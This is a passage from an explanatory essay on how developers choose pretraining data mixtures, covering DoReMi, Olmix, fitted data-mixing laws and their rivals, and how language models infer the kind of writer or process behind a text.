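| Academic and encyclopedic text | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Instructions with responses | 3.5% | 8.5% |

Developers switch mixtures at different points in pretraining. NVIDIA, whose recipe Soofi S adapts, changed the mixture 94% of the way through in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and about 75% of the way through in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The change in Ultra reduced the share of crawled web text from about 49% to 38%.

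The switch changes the weights in the loss but keeps the same formula. For Soofi S, errors on German text counted about twice as much in the average after the switch as before. The target is therefore not constant within a single training run, since it changes partway through at a point the developers choose.

### Why the training loss cannot rank mixtures

Choosing the mixture with the lowest training loss would put all the weight on the most predictable domain, even if that domain were one sentence repeated forever. For a given model, the weighted average of the domain losses is lowest when all the weight is on the domain with the smallest loss. Retraining the model for every mixture doesn't change this. Each possible model's loss is a straight-line function of the weights, and the lowest of many straight lines forms a curve that bulges upwards, so its minimum is always where one domain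 has all the weight.

Real training runs show the same problem in a milder form. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an earlier Ai2 model, compares the training losses on two datasets and warns that the lower loss shows only which dataset is easier to learn. The loss of Soofi S fell sharply when its second training stage began, which Droste and colleagues attribute to the change of data.

Testing both models on the same unseen text removes this problem, but someone has to choose the text. Heineman compared models with seven billion parameters after 500 billion tokens of training. Training on the data for Olmo 3 gave a higher loss on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus than training on the data for its predecessor, Olmo 2, but better results on mathematics and Python code, so a developer who cared most about predicting ordinary web pages would have kept the old data.

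Choosing a mixture therefore involves two optimisations, one inside the other. Chen, Miao and colleagues, in their survey of data mixing, write it as a two-level problem. With $L_i$ as before, let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $S$ for the selection criterion, the score by which developers compare finished models (lower is better). Then

$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w} S(\theta(w))$$

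The inner problem is ordinary pretraining, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss on a given mixture. The outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the best score. Solving the outer problem directly would mean pretraining a full-sized model for every candidate mixture, so developers use approximations.

The simplest way to set mixture weights is to follow a rule. Builders of multilingual models often raise each language's natural share of the text to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to sum to one. A temperature $T$ above one flattens the distribution. If one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%, a temperature of 1.43 raises the smaller share to 3.9%, and a temperature of 3.33 raises it to 20%. Chen, Miao and colleagues list models that used each of these temperatures. The rule needs no extra training, but someone still has to choose the temperature.

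Another shortcut is to try a few mixtures. DeepMind compared seven for its model Gopher, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and chose the one that did well across four sets of test text. It had already set Wikipedia at 2% and code at 3%, because it wanted the model to train mainly on prose but see some programming.

### DoReMi: no domain left far behind

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) choose the weights more systematically, without outside tests. They look for weights that help a model do reasonably well on every domain in the collection. They can't simply minimize the highest domain loss, because most of the training might then go to a domain whose loss will stay high even with more training.

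They therefore begin by training a small reference model on some initial mixture. The gap between another model's loss and the reference model's loss, the excess loss, is a rough measure of how much that model still has to learn. A second small model, the proxy, then trains under this rule:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{w} \sum_i w_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \right]$$

Training updates the proxy's parameters to reduce the weighted excess loss and updates the domain weights to increase it, which shifts weight towards the domains where the proxy's excess loss is highest. Each step multiplies a domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, their new weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. Xie and colleagues then discard the proxy and train a large model using the average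 of the domain weights over the proxy's whole training run.

DoReMi used small models with 280 million parameters to set the mixture weights for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. General web text from Common Crawl rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, while biomedical papers fell from 11% to 0.5%, arXiv papers from 11% to 0.4% and code from 4% to 2%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the Pile's original weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

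Its loss was lower on all 22 domains, even those whose weights had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples and very unpredictable ones offer little to learn, so both can be given less weight without much harm. The extra training on the domains in between may then lower loss on every domain. If so, the original weights were inefficient, and a developer could improve them without deciding which domains matter most. The developer has to make that decision only when any further improvement on one domain would raise the loss on another.

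The method takes the list of domains as given, although it seems to need no view about what a model is for. The Pile counts the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron as one domain and a large sample of the web as another, and the rule protects the domain with the highest excess loss, whatever its size or use. The result also depends on the initial mixture, which determines what the reference model can do, and on the size of the proxy. When the proxy had one billion parameters instead of 280 million, a different collection of web text gained the most weight. More recently, Orlovic, Tonin and Cevher, in *Optimistic Online Learning for Data Mixture Optimization*, changed the update rule to use the two latest estimates of the excess loss, and they report more stable mixtures.

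In *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a method like DoReMi measures only how well the model fits its training domains, so it also depends on the assumption that a good fit there will carry over to other uses. The alternative is to score the model on separate data that represents those uses.

### Olmix: the lowest average error on chosen tests

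Ai2 took that alternative for Olmo 3. *Olmix* selects mixtures by a model's average error on 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering. For each question, the researchers take minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then divide by the answer's length in bytes to get bits per byte. A model that gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16 scores 4 bits ÷ 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. This is the next-token loss in different units, applied to answers that the developers selected. Small models get many of these questions wrong, but their scores still improve when they give the correct answers a higher probability.

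In the first of three steps, the researchers train many proxy models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, giving every proxy a different random mixture. Three runs per domain plus three more were enough, or 75 runs for 24 web topics. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so all 75 runs together took about 7% of the compute for one run of the billion-parameter models on which Chen, Murray and colleagues tested the results. The mixtures ranked in nearly the same order on the proxies as on those larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters.

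Second, they fit a separate formula for each task to predict the model's error on it from the mixture weights. Fitting one formula to the average error across all tasks worked less well, presumably because coding and trivia benefit from different text.

Third, they search for the weights with the lowest predicted average error, subject to a cap and a penalty. If $\hat{f}_i$ is the fitted formula for task $i$, $n$ the number of tasks, and $w^{\text{nat}}$ the natural proportions, they minimise

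$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{f}_i(w) + \lambda\, D(w \,\|\, w^{\text{nat}}) \quad \text{with} \quad w_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R} \text{ for every domain } j$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of tokens available in domain $j$, and $R$ is the length of the training run. The cap keeps the run from using any domain more than $k$ times. If code were 5% of a pool as large as the run, a mixture with 40% code would use the code eight times, so a cap of four would limit code to 20% of the mixture. The penalty is the mixture's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the natural proportions, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.

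Chen, Murray and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on mixtures proposed with and without the penalty. The mixture with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ did best, even though the exact optimum, found without the penalty, had the lowest predicted error.

The reversal occurs because the formulas fit the proxies imperfectly and the proxies are an imperfect guide to larger models. A search for the lowest prediction favours good mixtures, but also mixtures whose predictions happen to be too low. Among a hundred equally good mixtures with small random errors in their predictions, the exact solver would pick the one whose prediction was too low by the most, and it would perform worse than predicted. Predictions are probably also less reliable far from the natural proportions, because the random mixtures used for the proxies clustered around those proportions. The penalty keeps the solution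 closer to mixtures like those the researchers had tried.

Chen, Murray and colleagues then imitated the development of a real model, in which teams keep adding, revising and removing datasets. After five updates they had 64 domains. Repeating the whole procedure after each update took 832 proxy runs and improved the average error by 12.2% compared with natural proportions. A version with fewer runs grouped the domains that an update hadn't affected into a single domain and kept their relative weights fixed. For example, if three old domains had weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the procedure gave a new fourth domain 0.6, the old ones would shrink to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. This version improved the average error by 11.6% with 216 runs. Another version, which recomputed a few more of the weights, improved it by 12.0%. Training on that version's best mixture took about 20,000 steps to match the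 performance that natural proportions reached at the end of 61,000.

These gains are large for a change that leaves the model and the loss formula alone. They are measured by the same average that the procedure minimises, so they are good evidence that the search works, but they don't show that this average is the right thing to improve.

### Tests, supply and convenience

The mixture depends on the tests used to choose it. *Olmo 3* reports that when Ai2 switched to a set of tests emphasising question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured the corresponding ability. How the tests are counted also matters. The average in *Olmix* treats parts of a benchmark, such as its programming languages, as separate tasks. Ai2's test suite includes a set of coding problems translated into 17 programming languages. If each language counted as a task, that set would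 make up about a third of a 52-task average.

DoReMi cut the Pile's arXiv papers to almost nothing and more than halved its code, while Ai2, using Olmix, made more than two passes through its arXiv papers and three through its code. The two data pools differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the direction is what one would expect, since Olmix's score includes many mathematics and coding tests and DoReMi's includes none. The two approaches can also produce similar mixtures. On a collection that Google had built for its model GLaM, DoReMi's weights were fairly close to those Google had tuned on tests. DoReMi gave 51% to web pages and 17% to books, compared with Google's 42% and 20%.

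Benchmarks also influence the training text before anyone sets a weight. *OLMoE* reports that DCLM, a widely used web dataset, was developed through experiments aimed at raising scores on MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam) and other benchmarks. Ai2 modelled much of Olmo 3's filtering on DCLM. The connection is closer in midtraining. Ai2 took the 7,500 practice problems that come with a mathematics benchmark called MATH, generated 100 similar problems from each, and added solutions and discussions. A short trial with this text raised the model's score on the benchmark by 13.2 points. Ai2 kept four other benchmarks out of development to check that it was not merely fitting its own tests.

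The supply of text affects the mixture weights separately from the tests. Chen, Murray and colleagues kept the tests and the loss formula the same while loosening the cap on repetition from two passes to five and then removing it. The weight on web pages about software development rose at every step, while the weight on literature fell. With a tight cap, the model trains on more literature largely because there aren't enough pages about software.

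Tests and supply don't explain all of the weights. Ai2 optimised the weights of its web topics on DCLM because its own web pages weren't ready, and assumed the results would carry over. It fixed code at 25% of the mixture while it compared programming languages. The PDFs arrived late, so Ai2 fitted them around weights it had already settled. Droste and colleagues raised the share of German because they wanted a German model.

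In pretraining, the tests affect only which text the model has to predict. They contribute nothing to the gradients that adjust its parameters, so none of this makes the model itself pursue high test scores. But the tests do matter for completeness, the question of whether naming the criterion settles what earns a reward. Olmo 3 trained on its mathematical web pages four or five times, and on at most a third of the other web pages in its pool. Nobody could work that out from the next-token loss without also knowing Ai2's tests, its limit on repetition and what its crawl had collected.

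## Can the effect of a mixture be predicted, and what do the fitted laws show?

Developers can often predict how a mixture will affect the loss on each domain by fitting a formula, called a data-mixing law, to the results of a few dozen small training runs. The predictions are usually good for mixtures similar to those tried, and worse when the large run repeats scarce text more often than the small ones did. The laws also measure how much the loss on one domain improves when the loss on another worsens, which is relevant to whether a single loss contains several objectives.

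### An exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, first trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and ordinary web pages, with code making up between 25% and 75% of the text. They measured the loss on unseen code and unseen web pages separately. The loss on each domain, minus a constant, fell exponentially as that domain's share rose, so equal increases in the share removed equal fractions of the loss above the constant.

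For any number of domains, the law is

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on unseen text from domain $i$, and $r_j$ is the mixture weight of domain $j$. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, given the size of the model and the length of training. The positive number $k_i$ sets the scale of the rest. The interaction coefficient $t_{ij}$ describes how training on domain $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$. More text from $j$ shrinks the exponential and lowers the loss on $i$ if $t_{ij}$ is negative, and raises the loss if it is positive.

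Suppose that $c$ is 2 and $k$ is 1, and that the coefficient is −2 for a domain's own text and 0 for all other text. If the domain makes up 25% of the mixture, its loss is $2 + e^{-0.5}$, or 2.61. At 50% the loss is 2.37, and at 75% it is 2.22. Each 25-point increase removes 39% of the remaining loss above 2.

Ye and colleagues then added books as a third domain and trained models on 32 mixtures. They fitted the law to 24 of these and used it to predict the losses on the other eight.

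| Domain | Average error of the law | Average error of guessing the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub code | 0.037 | 0.876 |
| Books | 0.007 | 0.133 |
| Web pages | 0.008 | 0.105 |

(The midpoint is halfway between the highest and lowest losses in the runs used for fitting.)

These small errors are weak evidence for an exponential over other formulas. Shares can only lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture mostly means interpolating between mixtures already tried, and Ye and colleagues accept that many formulas would do this well. A sum of separate exponentials, one for each domain, was about as accurate. Ye and colleagues preferred the single exponential because it has fewer parameters.

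### Reading the interaction coefficients

To see how different kinds of text affect one another, Ye and colleagues sorted the Pile into five broad domains: academic text, prose, dialogue, internet text, and "symbolic" text, meaning code and mathematics problems. Most pairs of domains were nearly unrelated, and the loss on a domain depended mainly on its own share of the mixture. But training on dialogue helped with internet text, and training on symbolic text raised the loss on prose.

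The chart of these results shows helpful pairs as positive numbers, although a helpful $t_{ij}$ is negative. For each test domain, Ye and colleagues divided all the coefficients by the one furthest from zero. That is usually the coefficient for the domain's own text, which is negative, so the division reverses the signs.

The signs of the coefficients are also less informative than they look. Because the shares sum to one, adding the same number to all of a domain's coefficients only multiplies the exponential by a constant, which changing $k_i$ can cancel. In the example above, coefficients of −2 and 0 with $k = 1$ make the same predictions as coefficients of −1 and 1 with $k = 0.37$, but the other text appears harmless in the first version and harmful in the second. The data determine only the difference between the two coefficients, which is 2 in both versions.

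This is what we should expect when the total amount of text is fixed. Adding code then means removing other text, so an experiment can show whether code is better or worse for prose than the text it replaced, but not whether code would do harm if a developer added it without removing anything. Likewise, "unrelated" means that the loss on one domain depends little on which other domains fill the rest of the mixture.

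### From small runs to a large one

A law fitted to small models applies only to models of that size and training length. In their survey, Chen and colleagues count this limitation as a source of considerable error, because the mixture, model size and amount of data jointly affect the loss.

Ye and colleagues got around this by combining three formulas. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures of the public RedPajama collection, using 30 billion tokens for each run. For each mixture, one formula extended the learning curves to 100 billion tokens, and a second extended the results to a one-billion-parameter model. They then fitted the third formula, the mixing law, to these extrapolated losses and used it to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on the Pile's test text.

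They then trained the billion-parameter model on that mixture and, for comparison, on RedPajama's default mixture. The optimised run reached the default run's final loss after 73% of the steps. Extrapolating the default run's learning curve suggests that it would have needed 48% more training to match the optimised run's final loss. The predicted losses were somewhat too low, but the predicted ranking of the mixtures was correct.

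The extrapolation matters because the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. When Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, the largest group that kept the same order across sizes contained only ten. Across different training lengths, the largest such group contained eleven.

They also applied the law to an already pretrained model. Training such a model further on Python code improves its Python but can make it worse at everything else. They used curves fitted to four trial mixtures of Python and the original text to predict the share of Python that would leave the final loss on the original text where it started. A run with that share kept this loss roughly unchanged and still improved the model's Python.

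### The law needs evaluation weights

To rank mixtures, a developer has to combine the losses on each domain into one number. Ye and colleagues use a weighted sum, $\sum_i s_i L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on domain $i$ and $s_i$ is that domain's evaluation weight. The evaluation weights describe the text on which the developer wants the model to do well, unlike the mixture weights, which describe the training text.

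Take two domains, A and B, that both behave like the example above, with $c = 2$, $k = 1$, a coefficient of −2 for a domain's own text and 0 for the other's. If A's share is $r$, the losses are

$$L_A = 2 + e^{-2r}, \qquad L_B = 2 + e^{-2(1-r)}$$

With equal evaluation weights, the best share is 0.5, by symmetry. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best share is where moving a little more text from B to A would lower A's weighted loss by exactly as much as it raised B's:

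$$0.7\, e^{-2r} = 0.3\, e^{-2(1-r)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.71.

| Evaluation weight of A | Best share of A | Loss on A | Loss on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 2.24 | 2.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.18 | 2.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

Every row uses the same law. It predicts the two losses for each share but does not determine the evaluation weights, which have to be set separately. Once A's weight passes about 0.88, the best mixture contains no text from B, even though the developer still gives B a small weight.

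The best share of 0.71 is close to the evaluation weight of 0.7 by coincidence. If the own-text coefficients were −4, extra text would bring diminishing returns sooner and the best share would be 0.61. Dai and Zheng offer a more general explanation of why the best training mixture differs from the evaluation weights. If limited capacity were the only constraint, the two would be identical, because a model trained with the evaluation weights would already divide its capacity in the best way for the evaluation. However, a model also needs to see enough examples of each skill, and some domains need more examples than others. The best mixture therefore gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn.

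Interactions between the domains also change the best share for A. If each domain's text also helped with the other, with a coefficient of −1, A's best share for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would rise from 0.71 to 0.92, because B's loss would increase less as its share shrank. If the coefficient were −2, the same as for a domain's own text, the mixture would not affect either loss.

### Rival formulas

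Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, proposed a simpler law that uses only a domain's own share $r_i$ and the number of training steps $s$:

$$L_i = A_i\, r_i^{-\alpha_i}\,\big(C_i + B_i\, s^{-\beta_i}\big)$$

The other symbols are constants fitted for each domain. If $\alpha_i$ is 0.1, for example, doubling the domain's share lowers its loss by about 7%, however long training has lasted. The law needs five constants per domain, or 110 for the 22 domains of the Pile. The exponential law needs 528 constants, and a new set must be fitted for every length of training.

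Ge and colleagues fitted the law to the earlier part of training runs and used it to predict the losses at the end, after 200,000 steps. The average error was below 0.2%, and no domain's error reached 1%. But these mixtures were among those used to fit the law. On two new mixtures of the Pile, the law explained 97% of the variation in a domain's loss on average, but only 79% for the worst domain. It also predicts an infinite loss for any domain with a share of zero. Ye and colleagues rejected formulas of this type for that reason, since a model that has never trained on a domain still predicts some of its text correctly.

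It is unclear which of the two laws fits better. Dai and Zheng refitted both to 64 models with one billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. The exponential law had a higher average relative error than BiMix (7.0% against 3.0%) but a lower average absolute error (0.059 against 0.144). Dividing the absolute error by the relative error gives a rough estimate of the typical loss. This is a little over 2 for the other formulas in the comparison, but almost 5 for BiMix and less than 1 for the exponential law. Two of the figures have probably been swapped, and it isn't obvious which two.

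The 64 models came from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), whose *RegMix* casts doubt on simple formulas. They trained 512 models with one million parameters each, all on different random mixtures, and plotted each domain's loss against its share. If a law like BiMix held, the points for each domain would lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. They nearly did for a collection of mathematics problems. But for most domains, including general web pages, models trained with the same share had quite different losses, so the rest of the mixture also mattered.

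This is evidence against laws that use only a domain's own share, but not against the exponential law, which includes every domain's share. The models were also tiny. Limited capacity makes domains compete, so the rest of the mixture may matter more at one million parameters than at one billion.

Liu and colleagues used a large set of decision trees instead of a fixed formula, with all the shares as inputs, because decision trees can follow almost any pattern. They fitted the trees to the results of the million-parameter models and predicted how the 64 larger models would rank by their loss on web pages. The rank correlation was 0.97, against 0.88 for a linear formula. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues found that the best type of formula depends on how many small runs are available, which may be why earlier comparisons disagreed. They also found that a version of the exponential law did best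 overall.

### Good mixtures and the best mixture

Telling good mixtures from bad ones is easier than finding the best. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 reference models on different mixtures, using 50 billion tokens each, and checked whether benchmark scores from shorter runs gave the same ranking. With 8 billion tokens per run, the average rank correlation across general knowledge, code and mathematics was 0.71 for all the mixtures and 0.47 for the best quarter. With 2 billion tokens, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.20. These are much lower than Liu and colleagues' 0.97, probably in part because benchmark scores are noisier than losses and harder for a small or briefly trained model to improve.

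Small runs can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues identified one cause in *Repetition Mismatch* (June 2026). They mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token collection of good Wikipedia articles, with a practically unlimited supply of web pages, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on unseen WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText.

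In a test with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was instead WikiText alone. That meant about two passes over each article in the short run, but it would have meant 32 in the full run, long after the model had stopped learning much from them. With 15% WikiText, the full run made about five passes over each article.

Shrinking the scarce source along with the run corrects this problem. If a test uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the WikiText articles, a given share of WikiText requires the same number of passes over the articles as in the full run. This correction reduced the error in the predicted share from 0.85 to 0.10. Extrapolating from runs of two lengths did equally well without the correction, but used 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tried instead of 6%.

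The correction made predictions worse for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. This model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText, so a sixteenth of the articles contained too little distinct text for it to learn from. All the models were small by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues judged mixtures only by their loss on the scarce, high-quality text. Still, the problem should get worse as the gap between the test and final runs widens. Zhou and colleagues knew of no published method for predicting mixtures that accounted for the number of passes. Ai2's cap on repetition keeps extreme mixtures out of the final run, but it doesn't make the small runs repeat text as often as the large one will.

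### When a straight line is enough

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) argues that the choice of formula matters less than which mixtures the small models are trained on. Developers usually draw these mixtures at random around the natural proportions. With hundreds of domains, the mixtures are so alike that the small models hardly differ, and developers cannot tell which domains helped, whatever formula they fit.

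Baniecki and colleagues use extreme mixtures instead. They put the domains in a random order and fill each one up to its cap, the largest share that avoids repeating text in the final run, until the mixture is full. The remaining domains get nothing. A second run reverses the order, so the domains missing from the first run are added first. Each domain is then plentiful in some runs and absent from others, which makes its effect much easier to see.

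With 24 domains, predictions worked whether the small runs used ordinary random mixtures or extreme ones. With 288 domains, predictions from ordinary random mixtures had a rank correlation of at most 0.39 with the measured results, even after 1,024 small runs and regardless of the formula. With extreme mixtures, a linear formula did as well as the best of the more complicated ones.

This is consistent with the exponential law, because when a corpus has 288 domains, most of the caps are only a few per cent of the mixture, and an exponential curve is almost straight over such a short range. However, the shape of the formula changes which mixture looks best. In the example with domains A and B, an even split was best because both curves flatten out. With straight lines and equal evaluation weights, every split would be equally good, and with unequal weights the whole mixture would go to one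 domain. LinMix therefore fills the most valuable domain to its cap, then the next, until the mixture is full, so any balance in the result comes from the caps.

The best domains depended heavily on the test. Baniecki and colleagues trained models with four billion parameters on mixtures chosen for three benchmarks. The mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had less code and mathematics than the natural proportions. The mixture for a programming test favoured code and web pages about software, and raised the score from 30% with natural proportions to 44%. The mixture for school mathematics favoured mathematics and science, and raised the score from 21% to 34%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gains in programming and mathematics are large.

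The coefficients in LinMix are relative, like those in the exponential law. Baniecki and colleagues shift them so that their average is zero, so a positive coefficient means that a domain is worth more than the average domain for the chosen test. A domain with a negative coefficient may still teach the model something useful, but other text in its place would help more.

### Separate losses and separate objectives

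Developers can use the interaction coefficients to measure how much domains compete, although having a separate loss for each domain doesn't make the domains separate objectives. In the earlier split between documents with an even and an odd number of characters, the two coefficients in the formula for each half's loss would be equal, and changing the mixture wouldn't affect either loss. For code and prose the coefficients differ, so giving more weight to one raises the loss on the other.

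The coefficients don't show whether code and prose compete for training tokens or for the model's capacity. Longer training would reduce a conflict over tokens, provided there was enough fresh prose, but a conflict over capacity would require a larger model. Dai and Zheng's formula has a separate term for each cause, while the exponential law combines them in one coefficient. A conflict between domains in a model with 70 million parameters may also be much weaker in a larger one.

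The fitted laws also can't be used to count objectives. When Ye and colleagues didn't know which domains their test text contained, they assumed some number of hidden domains and fitted the domains' weights along with the law's other parameters. On test text that came from five domains, the predictions were good with five hidden domains and remained good with many more. Researchers choose the number of domains for convenience, as Baniecki and colleagues did when they divided similar web text into 24 domains and then into 288.

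The laws show that the separate losses are not enough to rank mixtures when each is better at something. Li and colleagues compared two simple mixtures with their 96 reference models. One used equal amounts of every dataset and would have ranked 9th on general knowledge, 44th on code and 57th on mathematics. The other was set by hand and would have ranked 94th, 5th and 28th on the same measures. The difference in general knowledge was smaller than the ranks suggest, with scores of 59.0% and 58.1%, but the code scores were 18.3% and 24.6%. Even if a perfect mixing law had predicted these results, a developer would still have had to decide whether gaining six points on code was worth losing one on general knowledge.

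## How many different processes produced the text?

The text in a training set comes from far more processes than the set has domains, and nobody can count them exactly. A single domain includes writers who differ in knowledge, aims and honesty, as well as text that no person wrote. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of writer or program is producing it. Experiments show that language models do this, though the evidence is clearer for artificial data than for ordinary prose. The variety of sources doesn't create multiple objectives, because one model is trained on all of them with the same loss.

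### Two ways to sort the same pages

The 24 web topics that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which also sorts the same pages into 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and customer reviews. A bread recipe has the same topic as a restaurant review but the same format as instructions for changing a tyre. A page's topic only weakly predicts its format. The two labels scored about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that each determines the other.

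Whether documents are sorted by topic or by format affects the model trained on them. Wettig and colleagues looked for the data mixture that would give the best combined performance on MMLU and HellaSwag, once by reweighting topics and once by reweighting formats. They then trained billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures.

| Mixture | HellaSwag (common sense) | ARC-Easy (school science) | Average of nine tests |
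| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural proportions | 57.5% | 62.2% | 51.6% |
| Topics reweighted | 56.2% | 70.3% | 53.7% |
| Formats reweighted | 60.9% | 65.8% | 53.4% |
| Both reweighted | 60.1% | 69.7% | 54.6% |

The pool of pages, the loss formula and the target tests stayed the same. Reweighting topics improved results most on school science and slightly lowered them on common sense, while reweighting formats improved both. A developer can adjust the mixture only by the differences used to sort the pages.

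Sorting by website instead would have produced about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million smaller ones. Wettig and colleagues wanted categories that people could understand and compare, and they say theirs are not a "ground truth".

Pages with the same topic and format still differ in ways that matter. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects pages for their educational value, raised the average score by 2.6 points. Randomly chosen pages with the same proportions of topics and formats gave 84% of that gain, so this filter worked mostly by changing the mixture. For the DCLM filter the figure was only 35%, so most of its benefit came from choosing among pages with the same topic and format.

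### Inferring who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas of MIT imagines an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one list of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and no article is labeled with its author's type.

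Suppose the lists are equally long and do not overlap. A statement from list A is then twice as likely to come from an A-type author as from an O-type author, and it cannot come from a B-type author. The ideal predictor has the same formula as before, with the author's type in place of the domain.

| Statements so far | Probability of A-type | B-type | O-type | Probability that the next statement is from list A |
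| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One from list A | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Three from list A | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Five from list A | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Five from list A, then one from list B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Andreas trained a small LSTM, a type of network common before transformers, on 10,000 articles of this kind, each with ten statements. A simple classifier identified the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the fifth token. If each token is one statement, that is about the highest accuracy possible. An O-type author has a one in 16 chance of taking the first five statements from the same list, and the article so far then looks like the work of an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of the articles are O-type, even a perfect classifier would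 be wrong about 2% of the time.

The network could also write like a particular type of author. When Andreas started it from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. But the network as a whole was not consistent about the disputed statements. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to have its own beliefs about such questions, because the beliefs belong to whichever author it is modelling at the time.

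Product reviews are a real domain with a similar structure, because reviewers disagree about whether the same products are good. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable. On film reviews, it matched the reviewers' ratings 92% of the time. Setting the unit to a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

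Honesty varies within a domain too. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. Andreas reports that a model answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed any answers. Current models know much more, but the prompts had the same kind of effect as the factmonster.com and 4chan addresses.

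Some text has no author with beliefs or aims, as Andreas notes, because a program generated it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally show that a user is speaking. The model continued with closing brackets and software settings, as if the request were a line stored in a Jupyter notebook, a type of file for running code. The prompt could have come from a person asking for a poem or from a program saving a file, and the continuation fitted the program.

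### Learning a process from its output

Inference about the source may also explain in-context learning, the ability of models to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to learn from lists of examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues suggest in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model infers which kind of document the prompt comes from.

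In Xie and colleagues' theory, every training document has a hidden concept that governs how the text develops. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Examples in the prompt shift the odds towards the right concept, just as context does for domains. A prompt that strings examples together is unlike real text, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the right answer still becomes the most likely one as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the joins between examples obscure.

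One experiment used hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators. Each generator moves between internal states that a reader can't see and emits a visible token at each move. Networks trained on a mixture of five generators became more accurate as prompts contained more examples. A network trained on only one of the five did not, so learning from the prompt required a variety of sources in training.

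The loss did not fully determine this ability. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss on unseen text than the largest transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but completed more of the longest prompts correctly (96% against 85%).

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the theory to steering, in which researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction. On this account, examples in a prompt supply evidence for a concept, whereas steering changes the concept's prior probability.

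The source can also change state partway through a document, as when a new person joins a comment thread. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes learning how a process works from tracking its current state. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the possible states.

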